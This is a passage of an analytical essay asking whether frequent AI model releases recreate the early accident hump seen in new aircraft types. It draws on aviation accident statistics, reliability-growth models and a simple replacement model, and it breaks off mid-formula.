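# Early accident rates of new aircraft types and the frequent replacement of AI models

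## The question and the terms it needs

When an airliner of a new design enters service, engineers have tested it and a regulator has certified it, but airlines have yet to fly it through several winters with ordinary crews and maintenance. New designs have often had more accidents per flight in these first years than later, once investigators had found the hidden faults and pilots had learned how the aircraft behaves. This pattern is the early accident hump. Analysts look for it by sorting accidents by aircraft design, as a chapter of Allianz's 2014 *Global Aviation Safety Study* does.

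Developers of large AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also release new designs, and they do so every few months. Each release replaces a model that people had used heavily and come to know. If a new AI model is like a new aircraft type, each replacement may discard some of that experience and bring back a period of higher risk.

### The argument and three replies

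Testing before release finds only some of the faults in a complicated system. The rest appear in use, because users create combinations that no tester tried. People also need time to learn where a new system fails. Both problems shrink with experience, so the failure rate starts high and falls towards a floor, the rate that remains once the early faults and the inexperience are gone. This reasoning should apply beyond aircraft to any system too complicated to check fully before release, which surely includes a large AI model. If each new model arrives before the previous one has reached its floor, anyone who always uses the newest model goes from one early period straight into another, and the failure rate for AI use as a whole may stay above the floor.

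The timing could be even worse for AI models than for aircraft. Airlines take delivery of a new type a few aircraft at a time, so most flights in its first year are still on older types. A developer can move millions of people to a new model in a day, so the heaviest use can come when there is the least experience with the model.

One reply is that much of what people learn on one model carries over to the next. The same engineers build the next model, using the same test suites and records of past incidents, and many of users' habits still work. Carry-over is the share of what people learned on one model that still protects users of the next. If it is nearly complete, replacing a model loses almost none of that protection, so the argument holds only if carry-over is low.

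Another reply is that experience accumulates faster with AI models. Calendar months may be a poor measure of experience for a product used this heavily. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, handles about 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute through the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Faults can surface quickly at that volume. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the release log of the company behind ChatGPT, records that two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched on 22 September 2026 and that a bug in how they handled images was fixed three days later. But people learn from a failure only if somebody notices it. An airliner crash is always noticed, and investigators spend months on it, while a wrong answer in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed.

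Developers tend to offer a third reply, that each generation is better than the last. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gives the launch of "safer and more capable models" as its reason for retiring old ones. If that is right, a new model might fail less often in its worst month than the old one did in its best, and staying with the old one would be more dangerous. But OpenAI is describing its own products, and progress can be uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's flagship of November 2026 solved extremely hard problems yet struggled to work out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, and it concerns usefulness more than accidents. Still, in the launch message, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to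 work with.

These replies conflict somewhat. A new model that differs more from its predecessor has more room to be better, but experience with the old model is also less likely to apply to it.

### Accident rates and exposure

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of use over the same period. For aircraft, exposure is usually measured in departures or flight hours, and for AI models it might be measured in requests or completed tasks.

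Accident rates depend on which events are counted and which flights they are divided by. For 2014, Allianz's *How aviation safety has improved* gives a global rate of 0.23 jet hull losses (aircraft destroyed or beyond repair) per million flights. For the same year, Burin (2015), in *2014 Year in Review*, reported 0.13 major accidents per million departures for Western-built commercial jets. The two figures are compatible because they cover different events and fleets. Measures can also move in opposite directions, as they did between 2013 and 2014, when the hull-loss rate fell from 0.41 to 0.23 but the fatality rate rose sharply. Over longer periods, almost every measure shows a clear improvement. Allianz reports 133 passenger deaths per 100 million passengers in 1962–1971 and fewer than two by 2014.

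AI has no settled unit of use equivalent to a departure in aviation. A one-line chat reply counts as one request, and so does an instruction that has a model rewrite software for several hours. A developer's failure rate per request could halve just because customers began to send more trivial requests. Any claim that a new model is riskier or safer than the old one therefore needs a stated unit and a check that people were using both for similar work.

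### Types, derivatives, generations and snapshots

An aircraft type is a certified design, such as the Boeing 727 or the Airbus A320. A derivative is a new variant of an existing type, certified partly on the basis of the earlier design. For example, the A320neo is an A320 derivative with new engines. The difference matters here because a derivative starts with some history from the type it is based on.

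A model generation is a newly trained AI model, or one that the developer has retrained heavily enough to release under a new name. A snapshot is a frozen version with its own dated name, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. Developers also offer names that they can redirect from one snapshot to another. In January 2026 OpenAI redirected gpt-realtime-mini, the name of a voice model, from an October 2025 snapshot to a December one, and told customers who needed the earlier version to request it by date. Another OpenAI name, chat-latest, points to the model ChatGPT currently runs, and received a new snapshot five times between late May and late November 2026. OpenAI advises businesses to build on other models, which is sensible because software that calls chat-latest can start using a different model without any change to its code.

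Some AI model releases look much more like derivatives of an existing aircraft type than like new types. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for programming. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, its release log lists new abilities and settings without indicating how much of the training was new. In aviation, a regulator decides how far a variant may rely on its parent type. Outsiders assessing an AI model have mostly its version number to go on, and marketing influences that number as much as technical considerations do.

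### What changes when a model changes

The thing people call a model is several layers of work, and a replacement need not touch all of them.

The core of an AI system is the model's weights, the many billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. The model first learns general patterns from a huge body of text. The developer then trains it further, on examples and graded answers, to follow requests, refuse dangerous ones and use tools. This later training also changes the weights, but the examples and grading methods exist separately, so the developer can reuse them for the next model. The rest of the system consists of the written instructions that accompany each request, the filters that check inputs and outputs, and the surrounding software, or harness, which gives the model its tools, search engine and permissions.

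Developers change these layers in different combinations. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster by reworking the software that serves it, and said the weights were unchanged. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, the looser of which is available only to verified organisations. The model can also change while the harness stays the same. In November 2026 OpenAI offered a harness for clinical questions with a choice of four models, two from the GPT-6.2 release and two older ones. A hospital that moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra could keep using that harness and whatever it had learned about how the harness works.

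However, new weights often come with other changes. GPT-6 Astra came with a monitor that looks for signs of misbehaviour during long tasks and can stop a conversation. GPT-6.2 changed how OpenAI's service preserves the model's earlier reasoning when a customer edits the start of a conversation, and customers had to consult a migration guide. So a business may face a new model and changes to the software around it in the same week, and if something then goes wrong, either could be the cause.

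Where the experience is kept also matters. A pilot who changes aircraft remembers the old one, but AI models so far seem to gather little experience of this kind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and reports little evidence that they learn from the repetition. The lessons of a model's failures are therefore kept mostly by people, in engineers' test suites, customers' instructions and checks, and users' sense of when to be suspicious. These remain when the model is replaced, though they may not fit the new one. Corrections that the developer trained into the old model's weights are lost unless the developer makes them again.

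### The pace of replacement

The dates on which OpenAI's general-purpose flagships reached outside software developers give a sense of the rhythm.

| Model | Date of release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
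| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

That is seven successors in 467 days, or one about every 67 days, leaving out the smaller and specialised models.

Rival companies release models at a similar pace. In July 2026, four developers released leading models within 17 days, by the dates in the Taiwanese news report *AI戰場白熱化* (商傳媒, 2026). The models were xAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Indian newspaper report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (Amar Ujala, 2026) counted 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 from those companies so far that year. These totals include light, cheap models as well as flagships.

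Even a model's release date can be unclear. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, but at first only selected cyber-security defenders could use it, as FORSMILE notes. TecAdmin dates the release to 10 November. Anyone measuring a model's first months in service would have to choose which day to count from.

The best long-run figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores from more than 50 tests into one index of capability. In July 2026 it published a history of which models had led that index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the leader changed 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and no model after GPT-4 led for as long as 100 days.

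For this figure, Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says that several tenures would lengthen moderately under a stricter rule. Some changes were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 displaced o1-mini. Few customers switch supplier every time the ranking changes, and for a business that stays with one developer, the relevant schedule is that developer's own. The ranking has kept changing since June. On a different index, from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

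A model that has lost first place can also stay in service. OpenAI, for instance, classes its models as active, deprecated (still available, but with a retirement date) or shut down, and a model that has lost the lead can remain active. Anthropic has said that it will not retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027. People also keep using older models. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces a ranking by user votes for the last full week of November 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, stood one place above the new Fable 5.2. The one-point gap was well inside the margin of error. The argument about a permanent hump therefore applies most strongly to people who switch to each new model as it appears. Someone who keeps the same model for a year is more like an airline with a settled fleet.

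### Why a forecaster would look at aircraft

A forecaster can estimate how likely something is from how often it happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for this approach because people who reason only from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic about it. A developer who knows every improvement in a new model is in a similar position.

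Every case belongs to many classes. A forecaster could estimate the chance that a particular flight will crash from the record of all aircraft, of that type, or of that airline over the past ten years, and the estimates will differ. Statistics alone is not enough to choose between the classes, so the forecaster has to argue that the members of the chosen class share the features that drive the outcome.

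Aircraft types are practical to study because they have names and dates of entry into service, airlines log their departures, and serious accidents rarely go unrecorded. The record is also long. Allianz cites 500 fatal accidents in the world's commercial jet fleet from 1959 to 2017. With such data, one can compare many designs by age and see whether their early years were worse. However, only 37 of those accidents occurred in the last ten years of the period, across every type in service. That leaves very few for any one recent design, so the evidence for a hump has to rely on older aircraft.

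New airliners and new AI models are both complicated products that experts test at length before handing them over to people who must learn to use them, and some of their faults emerge only in service. But other products share features with AI models that aircraft lack. Carmakers release redesigned models on a regular cycle and sell them to drivers with no special training. Software companies send out updates overnight and can withdraw a bad one the next morning.

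## What accident records show about new aircraft types

A graph in Allianz's 2014 study shows the early peak in accident rates most clearly. It plots accidents per million departures against years since introduction, with one line for each generation of airliner (a group of types of similar age and technology). The line for the current generation, which includes the A320 and the later 737s, starts above the lines for second-generation jets and early wide-bodies, then drops below two accidents per million departures within about two years. Allianz concludes that aircraft have historically had higher accident rates when they are first introduced and again at the end of their design life.

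If that is right, the hump is a general feature of new types. The argument about AI models depends on this, because a hump caused by a few types with bad designs or bad luck would not support it.

### Where the curve comes from

The graph doesn't give values for its points, and the text beside it is unreliable. Allianz writes that the propeller airliners of the 1950s had 27.2 accidents per million departures in their first ten years. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002) gives the same number as the rate for first-generation jets, such as the 707 and DC-8, between 1992 and 2001. Those jets were decades old by then, so Allianz seems to have mistakenly applied a figure for old jets to new propeller aircraft.

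Allianz also gives the 707 a rate of one death per 4.2 million departures, but its copy of Boeing's table lists 4.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, which is about 18 times as high. Allianz reports that nine of the 707's 74 fatal accidents happened in its first five years. That is 12% of the total, but Allianz does not give the share of the 707's departures that fell in those years, so we can't tell whether 12% is high or low.

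Allianz's graph closely resembles one in the 2002 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, which shows the same generations and also starts from the year of introduction. Boeing dropped the chart in July 2007, saying that its message had become misleading because many other factors had shaped the curves. Allianz published its version seven years later.

The label "years since introduction" is also ambiguous when applied to a whole generation. The years might be counted separately for each type, or from when the first type of the generation entered service. In the second case, the earliest points would cover only one or two types, and a single crash could shift them considerably.

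Airbus publishes its own figures by aircraft generation, but they cannot settle the matter. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, which runs to 2025, averages each generation's accident rate over ten years and begins each line in the generation's tenth year of service. The line for generation 4, the aircraft with fly-by-wire (computer-mediated) controls, starts in 1997, ten years into the A320's life by Airbus's count, so its first point combines the A320's earliest flights with the far more numerous flights of the mid-1990s. As the early years drop out of the average, an early hump and a steady improvement would both appear as a gentle decline.

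The early accident rates of later types are even harder to see in this series. The A380, 787 and A350 all joined generation 4 about twenty years or more after the A320, so their first flights are combined with millions made by established aircraft. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in generation 3, which it counts from 1980.

The Airbus series does show that newer technology goes with fewer accidents. In 2025 the ten-year average was 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for generation 3 and 0.04 for generation 4. Airbus has a commercial interest in that comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights that year. The averages also leave out the crash of a 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified it. Including it would add less than 0.01 to the generation 4 figure.

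### Four types that started badly

The de Havilland Comet 1, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Within two years, according to Allianz, design failures had destroyed four of the 21 aircraft and the rest were permanently out of service. Two of the four broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, near Elba and Naples, killing 56 people. British investigators submerged a Comet fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it again and again until the cabin tore open. They concluded that repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal.

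The Comet, the most famous new type to fail, fits the hump poorly. Metal fatigue builds up with use, and each of the two aircraft lost to it had made roughly a thousand flights. The danger grew as the aircraft aged, and it ended because the authorities grounded them. The Comet 1 also falls outside Boeing's statistics, which begin in 1959 and, of the Comets, include only the later Comet 4.

The early record of Boeing's 727 seems to fit the standard account better. Airlines began flying it in February 1964 and had about 200 by the end of 1965. Between August 1965 and February 1966, four of them crashed on approach to Chicago, Cincinnati, Salt Lake City and Tokyo, killing 264 people. The US Civil Aeronautics Board attributed the Cincinnati crash to the crew's failure to watch their altimeters and the Salt Lake City crash to the captain's failure to stop a steep descent in time. Investigators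 could not establish why the other two aircraft had flown into the water.

The board did not blame a broken part for either of the crashes it explained. The 727 could descend very quickly with its flaps extended, and pilots accustomed to propeller aircraft or earlier jets had to learn how early to add power. Airlines changed their training, and the 727 later had one of the better safety records of its era. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) lists the 727 at 1.24 hull losses per million departures over its whole life, compared with 1.47 for the DC-9 and 1.80 for the first 737s.

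The Airbus A320 brought fly-by-wire controls and a heavily automated cockpit to ordinary airliners in 1988. That June, about two months after the first passenger flights, one flew into trees during a low pass at an air show in Habsheim, France, killing three people. In February 1990 another hit the ground short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92. A third hit a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992 after its crew apparently set the wrong descent mode, killing 87. Airlines had about 250 A320s by then.

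French investigators concluded that the Habsheim pilots flew too low and too slowly and added power too late. At Bangalore, Indian investigators found that the crew let the aircraft descend with its engines at idle and did not notice the falling speed. In all three cases, the aircraft worked as its designers intended, but the pilots misjudged what it was doing. The distinction between a fault in the aircraft and inexperience in the crew is partly a matter of definition here, because a different cockpit might have made the mistakes easier to notice.

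The Boeing 737 MAX, a derivative of the 737, had a dangerous fault. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019 killed 157, as Flying's *Last Year Was Good For Airline Safety Despite Boeing Issues* (2020) records. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service. Official investigations found that in both crashes a false reading from a single sensor had set off flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators grounded the type for about 20 months while Boeing redesigned the system.

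The early accidents had different causes. The Comet and the MAX needed design changes, while the 727 and A320 mainly needed better training and clearer cockpit procedures.

### How one crash can distort an early rate

New types make few flights, which makes their accident rates very unstable. Suppose a new type has a true rate of 0.2 hull losses per million departures, and that airlines make 100,000 flights with it in its first year. The expected number of losses is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. For rare, independent events the number that occur follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* events, when λ are expected, is

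P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

The accident rate measured in that first year cannot be close to the true rate. With λ = 0.02, the chance of no loss is about 98%, which gives a measured rate of zero. The chance of exactly one loss is about 2%, which gives a measured rate of 10 per million, fifty times the true rate.

Small fleets make an individual type's accident rate vary widely, but they do not raise the average across types, so they do not create a hump on their own. The expected total across fifty such types is one crash in five million flights, which is still 0.2 per million. The bias comes when people choose types because they crashed early and then cite them as evidence.

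The MAX is a real example of both effects. At the end of 2018, after one crash, Boeing's table listed its rate as 4.90 hull losses per million departures, which implies about 204,000 flights. After the second crash, AirlineRatings' *How safe is the Boeing 737* put the rate at 7.21, which implies about 277,000 flights, and attributed the high rate to how few MAXs were flying.

The 737NG, the MAX's predecessor, had 0.19 hull losses per million departures to the end of 2018. At that rate, the expected number of MAX losses in 277,000 flights would be about 0.05, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 750. Airlines have introduced around 20 types and major derivatives since the A320, and a similar start by any of them might have attracted the same attention. Even so, the chance that at least one of them would start this badly by luck is under 3%.

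The first crash alone would have been much weaker evidence. Its probability under the same assumption was about 4%, so one early crash of this sort among 20 types would be unremarkable. The case against the MAX became overwhelming because the second crash had the same cause as the first. A statistical test that only counts accidents leaves out their causes, which are often the most useful information investigators have.

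### Types with clean early records

According to Boeing, airlines had not lost a single aircraft of five other recent types by the end of 2001: the 777, A330, A340, 737NG and 717. The 777 had by then been in service for six years. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) updates the figures to the end of 2025.

Hull losses per million departures since entry into service, with the number of losses in brackets:

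| Type | To end of 2001 | To end of 2018 | To end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 family, before the neo | 0.72 (9) | 0.19 (25) | 0.17 (32) |
| 737NG | 0 (0) | 0.19 (19) | 0.16 (23) |
| 737 MAX | – | 4.90 (1) | 0.27 (2) |
| A380 | – | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 787 | – | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| A350 | – | 0 (0) | 0.46 (1) |

The 787's zero excludes an Air India 787 that crashed just after take-off in June 2025, the first lost since airlines began flying the type in 2011. Boeing, like Airbus, leaves that crash out because its cause is undetermined. The A350's only loss came in January 2024, nine years after it entered service, when one landed on top of a coast guard aircraft at Tokyo. All 379 people on the A350 escaped, but five of the six on the other aircraft died.

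A record with no accidents can mislead as easily as a crash. When a type has had no losses in *N* flights, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate up to about 3/*N*. Airlines fly relatively few A380s, and they fly them on long routes, so the type had made fewer than a million departures by the end of 2018, after 11 years. It had no hull losses in that time, but this could not rule out a rate of 3 per million departures, more than 15 times that of the A320 family. It seems very unlikely that the A380 was that dangerous, but the reasons for thinking so come from its design and operation, because it had made too few flights for its accident record to show this.

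The 737NG is more informative because airlines fly it so often. All 19 of its hull losses up to 2018 came after 2001, so if anything its record got worse after the first few years, which is the opposite of a hump. But at 0.19 losses per million flights, we would expect only about one loss in five million early flights.

### Age, calendar year and airline

Even a clear fall in a type's accident rate might have nothing to do with experience with that type. Flying has become safer through better navigation, better air traffic control and systems that warn crews of high ground. These help all types, so a type will usually have a better record in its twentieth year than in its first simply because the twentieth year came later.

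The A320 is a good test because its accident rate fell so much. Boeing's figures imply about 12.5 million A320-family departures by the end of 2001 and about 132 million by the end of 2018. So 9 of the first 25 losses came in roughly the first tenth of those flights. If the risk per flight had been constant, the chance of at least nine happening that early would be about 1 in 3,000.

But the risk fell across aircraft types as a whole. Boeing's totals imply about 1.3 hull losses per million departures in 1992–2001 and roughly 0.8 in the next 17 years. If general improvements alone halved the A320's risk, a fairly generous assumption, the chance of seeing its accident pattern rises to about 1 in 50. This suggests that something specific to the A320 also improved. The calculation is rough because Boeing revises its estimates of departures and audited its accident list between the two editions.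 It also compares the next 17 years with an "early" period of 14 years, which is long for that label.

A full statistical separation runs into a problem of arithmetic. A type's age equals the calendar year minus its year of introduction. Suppose an analyst fits a model in which the logarithm of the accident rate depends on all three:

log(rate) = *a* × age + *b* × calendar year + *c* × year of introduction

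Adding any number to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *b* leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot show how much of a steady decline in accident rates is due to a type's age and how much to the calendar year. In principle, they can still show whether the decline slows as a type ages. If many types introduced in different decades all improved sharply in their first two or three years and slowly after that, steady progress in aviation could not explain the pattern. Testing for this requires the number of accidents and departures for each type in each year, which neither Boeing's nor Airbus's summaries include.

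Accident rates also vary with who operates an aircraft and for what purpose. For 1992–2001, Boeing counted 1.18 hull losses or fatal accidents per million departures on scheduled passenger flights and 2.32 on all other flights, such as cargo, charter and training. As types get older, they tend to move from scheduled passenger service to these other uses. The three 707s on Boeing's accident list for 2001 had their accidents at São Paulo, Monrovia and Lubumbashi, far from the large airlines that had introduced the type. Changes of owner probably explain part of the rise that Allianz reports at the end of an aircraft's life.

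The same effect can hide an early hump. If the most experienced airlines tend to buy new types first, those types will look safer in their early years than they would with an average airline. Singapore Airlines was the first to fly the A380, and All Nippon Airways the first to fly the 787, but Lion Air, a fast-growing low-cost airline, was among the earliest customers for the MAX.

The definition of a hull loss also favours new aircraft. Insurers and owners write off an aircraft when repairs would cost more than it is worth, so after a heavy landing they may repair a two-year-old jet but write off a 25-year-old one with the same damage. Of the 22 hull losses Boeing listed for 2005, only eight involved a death. Counting only fatal accidents avoids this distortion, but they are rarer, which makes the small-numbers problem worse.

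It is also easy to confuse a new type with a new aircraft. In September 2006, a 737-800 belonging to the Brazilian airline Gol collided with another aircraft, and all 154 people on board the 737 died. The Gol aircraft was 18 days old, but airlines had been flying the 737-800 for years, so the crash is not evidence about the early years of a type.

An ideal study would compare new and established types flown by the same airline, on similar routes, in the same year. Peer-reviewed estimates of that kind are hard to find. The familiar figures come from an insurer and two manufacturers, none of which adjusts for airline, route and year.

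### Whether the hump has shrunk

Boeing's tables allow a cruder comparison, which suggests that newer types have done well. The 2026 edition lists eight types and derivatives that entered service from 2007 onwards: the A380, 787, 747-8, A350, A220, A320neo, 737 MAX and A330neo. By the end of 2025 they had four hull losses together, including two MAXs. The published rates imply that the MAX, A350 and A320neo alone had made about 35 million departures, so the rate for the whole group is below 0.12 per million. If the Air India 787 is counted as a fifth loss, the rate is still below 0.15.

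Older A320s and 737NGs are a reasonable comparison for the new aircraft because similar airlines flew them in much the same years. Between 2019 and 2025 they had 11 hull losses in roughly 100 million departures, or about 0.11 per million. The new aircraft therefore had about the same accident rate. By contrast, the 727 in the 1960s and the A320 in the late 1980s had much higher accident rates than they did later.

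However, these figures cover the new types' first decade or so rather than their first year. Airlines made most of those 35 million flights after the fleets had grown, and the A320neo accounts for around 25 million of them. Such a total could hide a short period with a very high accident rate, and it nearly hides the MAX's. The MAX lost two aircraft in its first two years, within its first 277,000 flights, and none in about seven million flights since, so its rate fell from 7.21 to 0.27 per million flights.

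The typical early hump in accident rates has probably shrunk, at least for crashes, but an individual new type can still have a terrible start. Better training may be one reason. Crews once learned a new jet largely by practising emergencies in the air, but now they practise them in simulators. Boeing counts 74 hull losses since 1959 on training, test, ferry and similar flights, only one of them in the past decade.

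New types still have early faults. In November 2010 a badly made oil pipe caused an engine to burst on a Qantas A380. In January 2013 regulators grounded all 50 of the 787s then in service after batteries overheated on two of them. Nobody died in these incidents, and Qantas repaired its A380, so none counts as a hull loss. Boeing's and Airbus's tables therefore can't show whether such faults have become rarer or engineers and crews have become better at surviving them.

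## How failure rates fall with use, and what replacement does to the average

The 737 MAX became safer because two crashes exposed a fault and engineers then removed it. Engineers call a fall in failure rate that comes from finding and fixing faults "reliability growth". They have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in weapons and aircraft parts, and their formulas help show what happens to the average failure rate when people keep replacing a product before its early faults are gone.

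### From hidden fault to fix

In 2008 a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down. False readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air had caused the flight controls to command a dive, as James Albright, a retired US Air Force pilot, recounts in Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability*. The fault appeared only in very rare circumstances, and airlines had already been flying the A330 for 14 years.

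A hidden fault does no harm until something triggers it. When it causes a failure, somebody has to notice and report the failure, investigators have to trace the cause, and engineers have to design and test a change. Airlines then have to install the change on every aircraft of the type. The failure rate falls only when the change is installed, so the danger remains if any of these steps fails.

Weapons developers run the same loop before delivery and call it "test, analyze, and fix". The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that developers test again after each change, partly to check that it hasn't introduced a new fault. They leave some faults alone because a fix would cost too much or isn't feasible, and those faults become part of the floor on the failure rate. Many fixes work only partly, so planners estimate how much of a fault's failure rate each one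 will remove.

A little arithmetic shows why progress is fast at first and then slows. Suppose that fault *i* causes a failure in a fraction *λᵢ* of uses and that engineers remove it completely as soon as it has appeared once. The chance that it is still hidden after *n* uses is about e^(−*λᵢn*), so the expected failure rate is

rate after *n* uses = floor + Σ *λᵢ* e^(−*λᵢn*)

where the sum runs over all the fixable faults. A fault that strikes once in 1,000 uses will almost certainly have appeared after 10,000. One that strikes once in a million has a 99% chance of still being there. The common faults go first and take most of the failure rate with them, and after that each improvement is smaller and takes longer to arrive.

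Users go through a similar process, as the pilots of the early 727s did. Their fix is a new habit, though, which each pilot has to learn through training.

### The Duane power law

The best-known formula for reliability growth comes from J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, showed that several quite different machines had improved at remarkably similar rates during development. They included aircraft generators and a jet engine. If *C*(*T*) is the total number of failures so far divided by the total operating time *T*, then

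*C*(*T*) = *k T*^(−*α*)

where *k* sets the scale and *α* measures how quickly reliability improves. The points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and according to NIST, the US standards institute, many engineers have since seen the same pattern in their own data.

*Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter of the British handbook Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, gives values of *α* from about 0.1, where developers pay little attention to reliability, to 0.6, where they test hard and fix faults quickly. It recommends 0.4 for planning. At that value, each tenfold increase in operating time cuts *C* by 60%, so going from 10,000 hours to 100,000 reduces it only by the same proportion as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

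*C*(*T*) is an average since the start, so it overstates the current failure rate. The total number of failures is *kT*^(1−*α*), and its slope, the current rate, is (1−*α*)*C*(*T*), or 60% of the average when *α* is 0.4. *Reliability Assessment in the Presence of Reliability Growth* (Gross and Kamins, 1967) relays the same warning from a study of nine rocket programmes, all of which had become more reliable. The warning also applies to airliners, since the only crashes counted in the MAX's lifetime rate are still its two early ones.

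Duane's formula breaks down when *T* is very small or very large. It gives an infinite failure rate at *T* = 0, and a rate that keeps falling towards zero as *T* grows. It also assumes that engineers work steadily and fix faults promptly. If they save up their changes for a single release, the failure rate will stay level and then drop suddenly. More importantly here, the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems advises that a major redesign partly creates a new piece of equipment and needs a new starting point on the graph. Duane's formula does not give that point, so it does not account for carry-over from the old design.

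There is evidence that reliability growth often stops early. In the NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones examined 14 sets of failure data from engineering handbooks and a journal article. A short early decline followed by a constant rate fitted nine sets, and four showed no growth at all. In the ten sets that improved, the final failure rate averaged 17% of the initial one. The true improvement was probably smaller. In Jones's worked example, the initial rate is based only on the time of the first failure, so a failure that happens early by chance looks like the start of a decline. Even if a machine never improved, its first failure would come sooner than the average interval about 63% of the time.

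### The US Navy's model

Duane measured experience in hours. Trobaugh (1969), in *The Pure Birth Process Applied to Navy Aircraft Accidents*, measured it in accidents instead. Trobaugh was a young engineer at the US Naval Air Systems Command, which published this training project without adopting its conclusions. In his model, the rate after *n* accidents is

*a* + *g*·*m*^*n*

where *a* is the floor, *g* is the early excess and *m*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that remains after each accident. With *m* = 1 nobody learns anything and the rate stays constant.

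The Navy's real accident figures were classified, so Trobaugh tried the method on sample data. In one case the best fit had a floor of 2.17 accidents per 10,000 flight hours, an excess of 6.27 and an *m* of 0.982. Each accident reduces the remaining excess by 1.8%, so the excess halves after about 38 accidents.

In this model the rate starts at *a* + *g* and never falls below *a*, which avoids both of Duane's absurdities. But the model assumes all accidents are equally instructive, and it leaves out failures that do no serious damage, such as the 787's battery faults. It also assumes no delay between an accident and the fix, and has no rule for when the Navy buys a different aircraft.

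Trobaugh also describes Milton Kamins's RAND study of peacetime accidents in jet fighters. Kamins tried three curves and preferred one in which the accident rate is a constant floor plus an excess inversely proportional to years in service. The excess falls to half its first-year value in the second year and to a third of it in the third. This supports an early accident hump more directly than anything in the airliner tables, though fighter pilots fly very different missions from airline crews.

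Researchers disagree about how well such curves predict future failure rates. Trobaugh concluded that two years of data were enough to forecast an aircraft's accident rate fairly reliably. The National Research Council panel was much more sceptical. It would not support using growth models to predict future reliability without thorough validation, which it expected to show that the models fail beyond the very near future. Even a curve that fits a past decline well may predict poorly, because the next fault may be of a different kind or users may start to work under different conditions. If engineers test a machine in the cold, fix the faults they find and then test it in the heat, it may well fail more often than before.

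### A model of replacement

A simple model can give the average failure rate for someone who replaces a product repeatedly, which none of the above does. Its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

Let the accident rate at time *t* after a type enters service be

*r*(*t*) = 1 + *E*·e^(−*t*/*N*)

accidents per million uses. The floor is 1, which is close to the 1.32 accidents per million flights that IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports for 2025, most of which killed nobody. *E* is the starting excess, and it is 9 for a wholly new type. Such a type therefore starts at ten times its floor, a contrast at the upper end of the range that Jones found typical. *N* is the time constant, at first one year, so that 37% of the excess remains after one year and 14% after two. Other curves would do, but this one is easy to work with, and Jaaskelainen (1982), an engineer at Nokia,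 found that exponential models agreed well with practice.

If people use the type at a steady pace through a service life of *U* years, the average rate is

average = 1 + *E*·(*N*/*U*)·(1 − e^(−*U*/*N*))

For a type kept for ten years, the average is 1 + 9 × 0.1 × 1.00 = 1.9, and the bad first year is hardly visible in it. For a type replaced by a wholly new one after six months, the average is 1 + 9 × 2 × 0.393 = 8.1. The excess is still 5.5 when that type is retired, and its successor starts again at 9.

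Carry-over softens this. By the end of its life, a type's excess has fallen to *E*·e^(−*U*/*N*), so people have learned enough to remove 9 − *E*·e^(−*U*/*N*) of the original 9. If a share *c* of that still protects users of the next type, the next starting excess is

9 − *c*·(9 − *E*·e^(−*U*/*N*))

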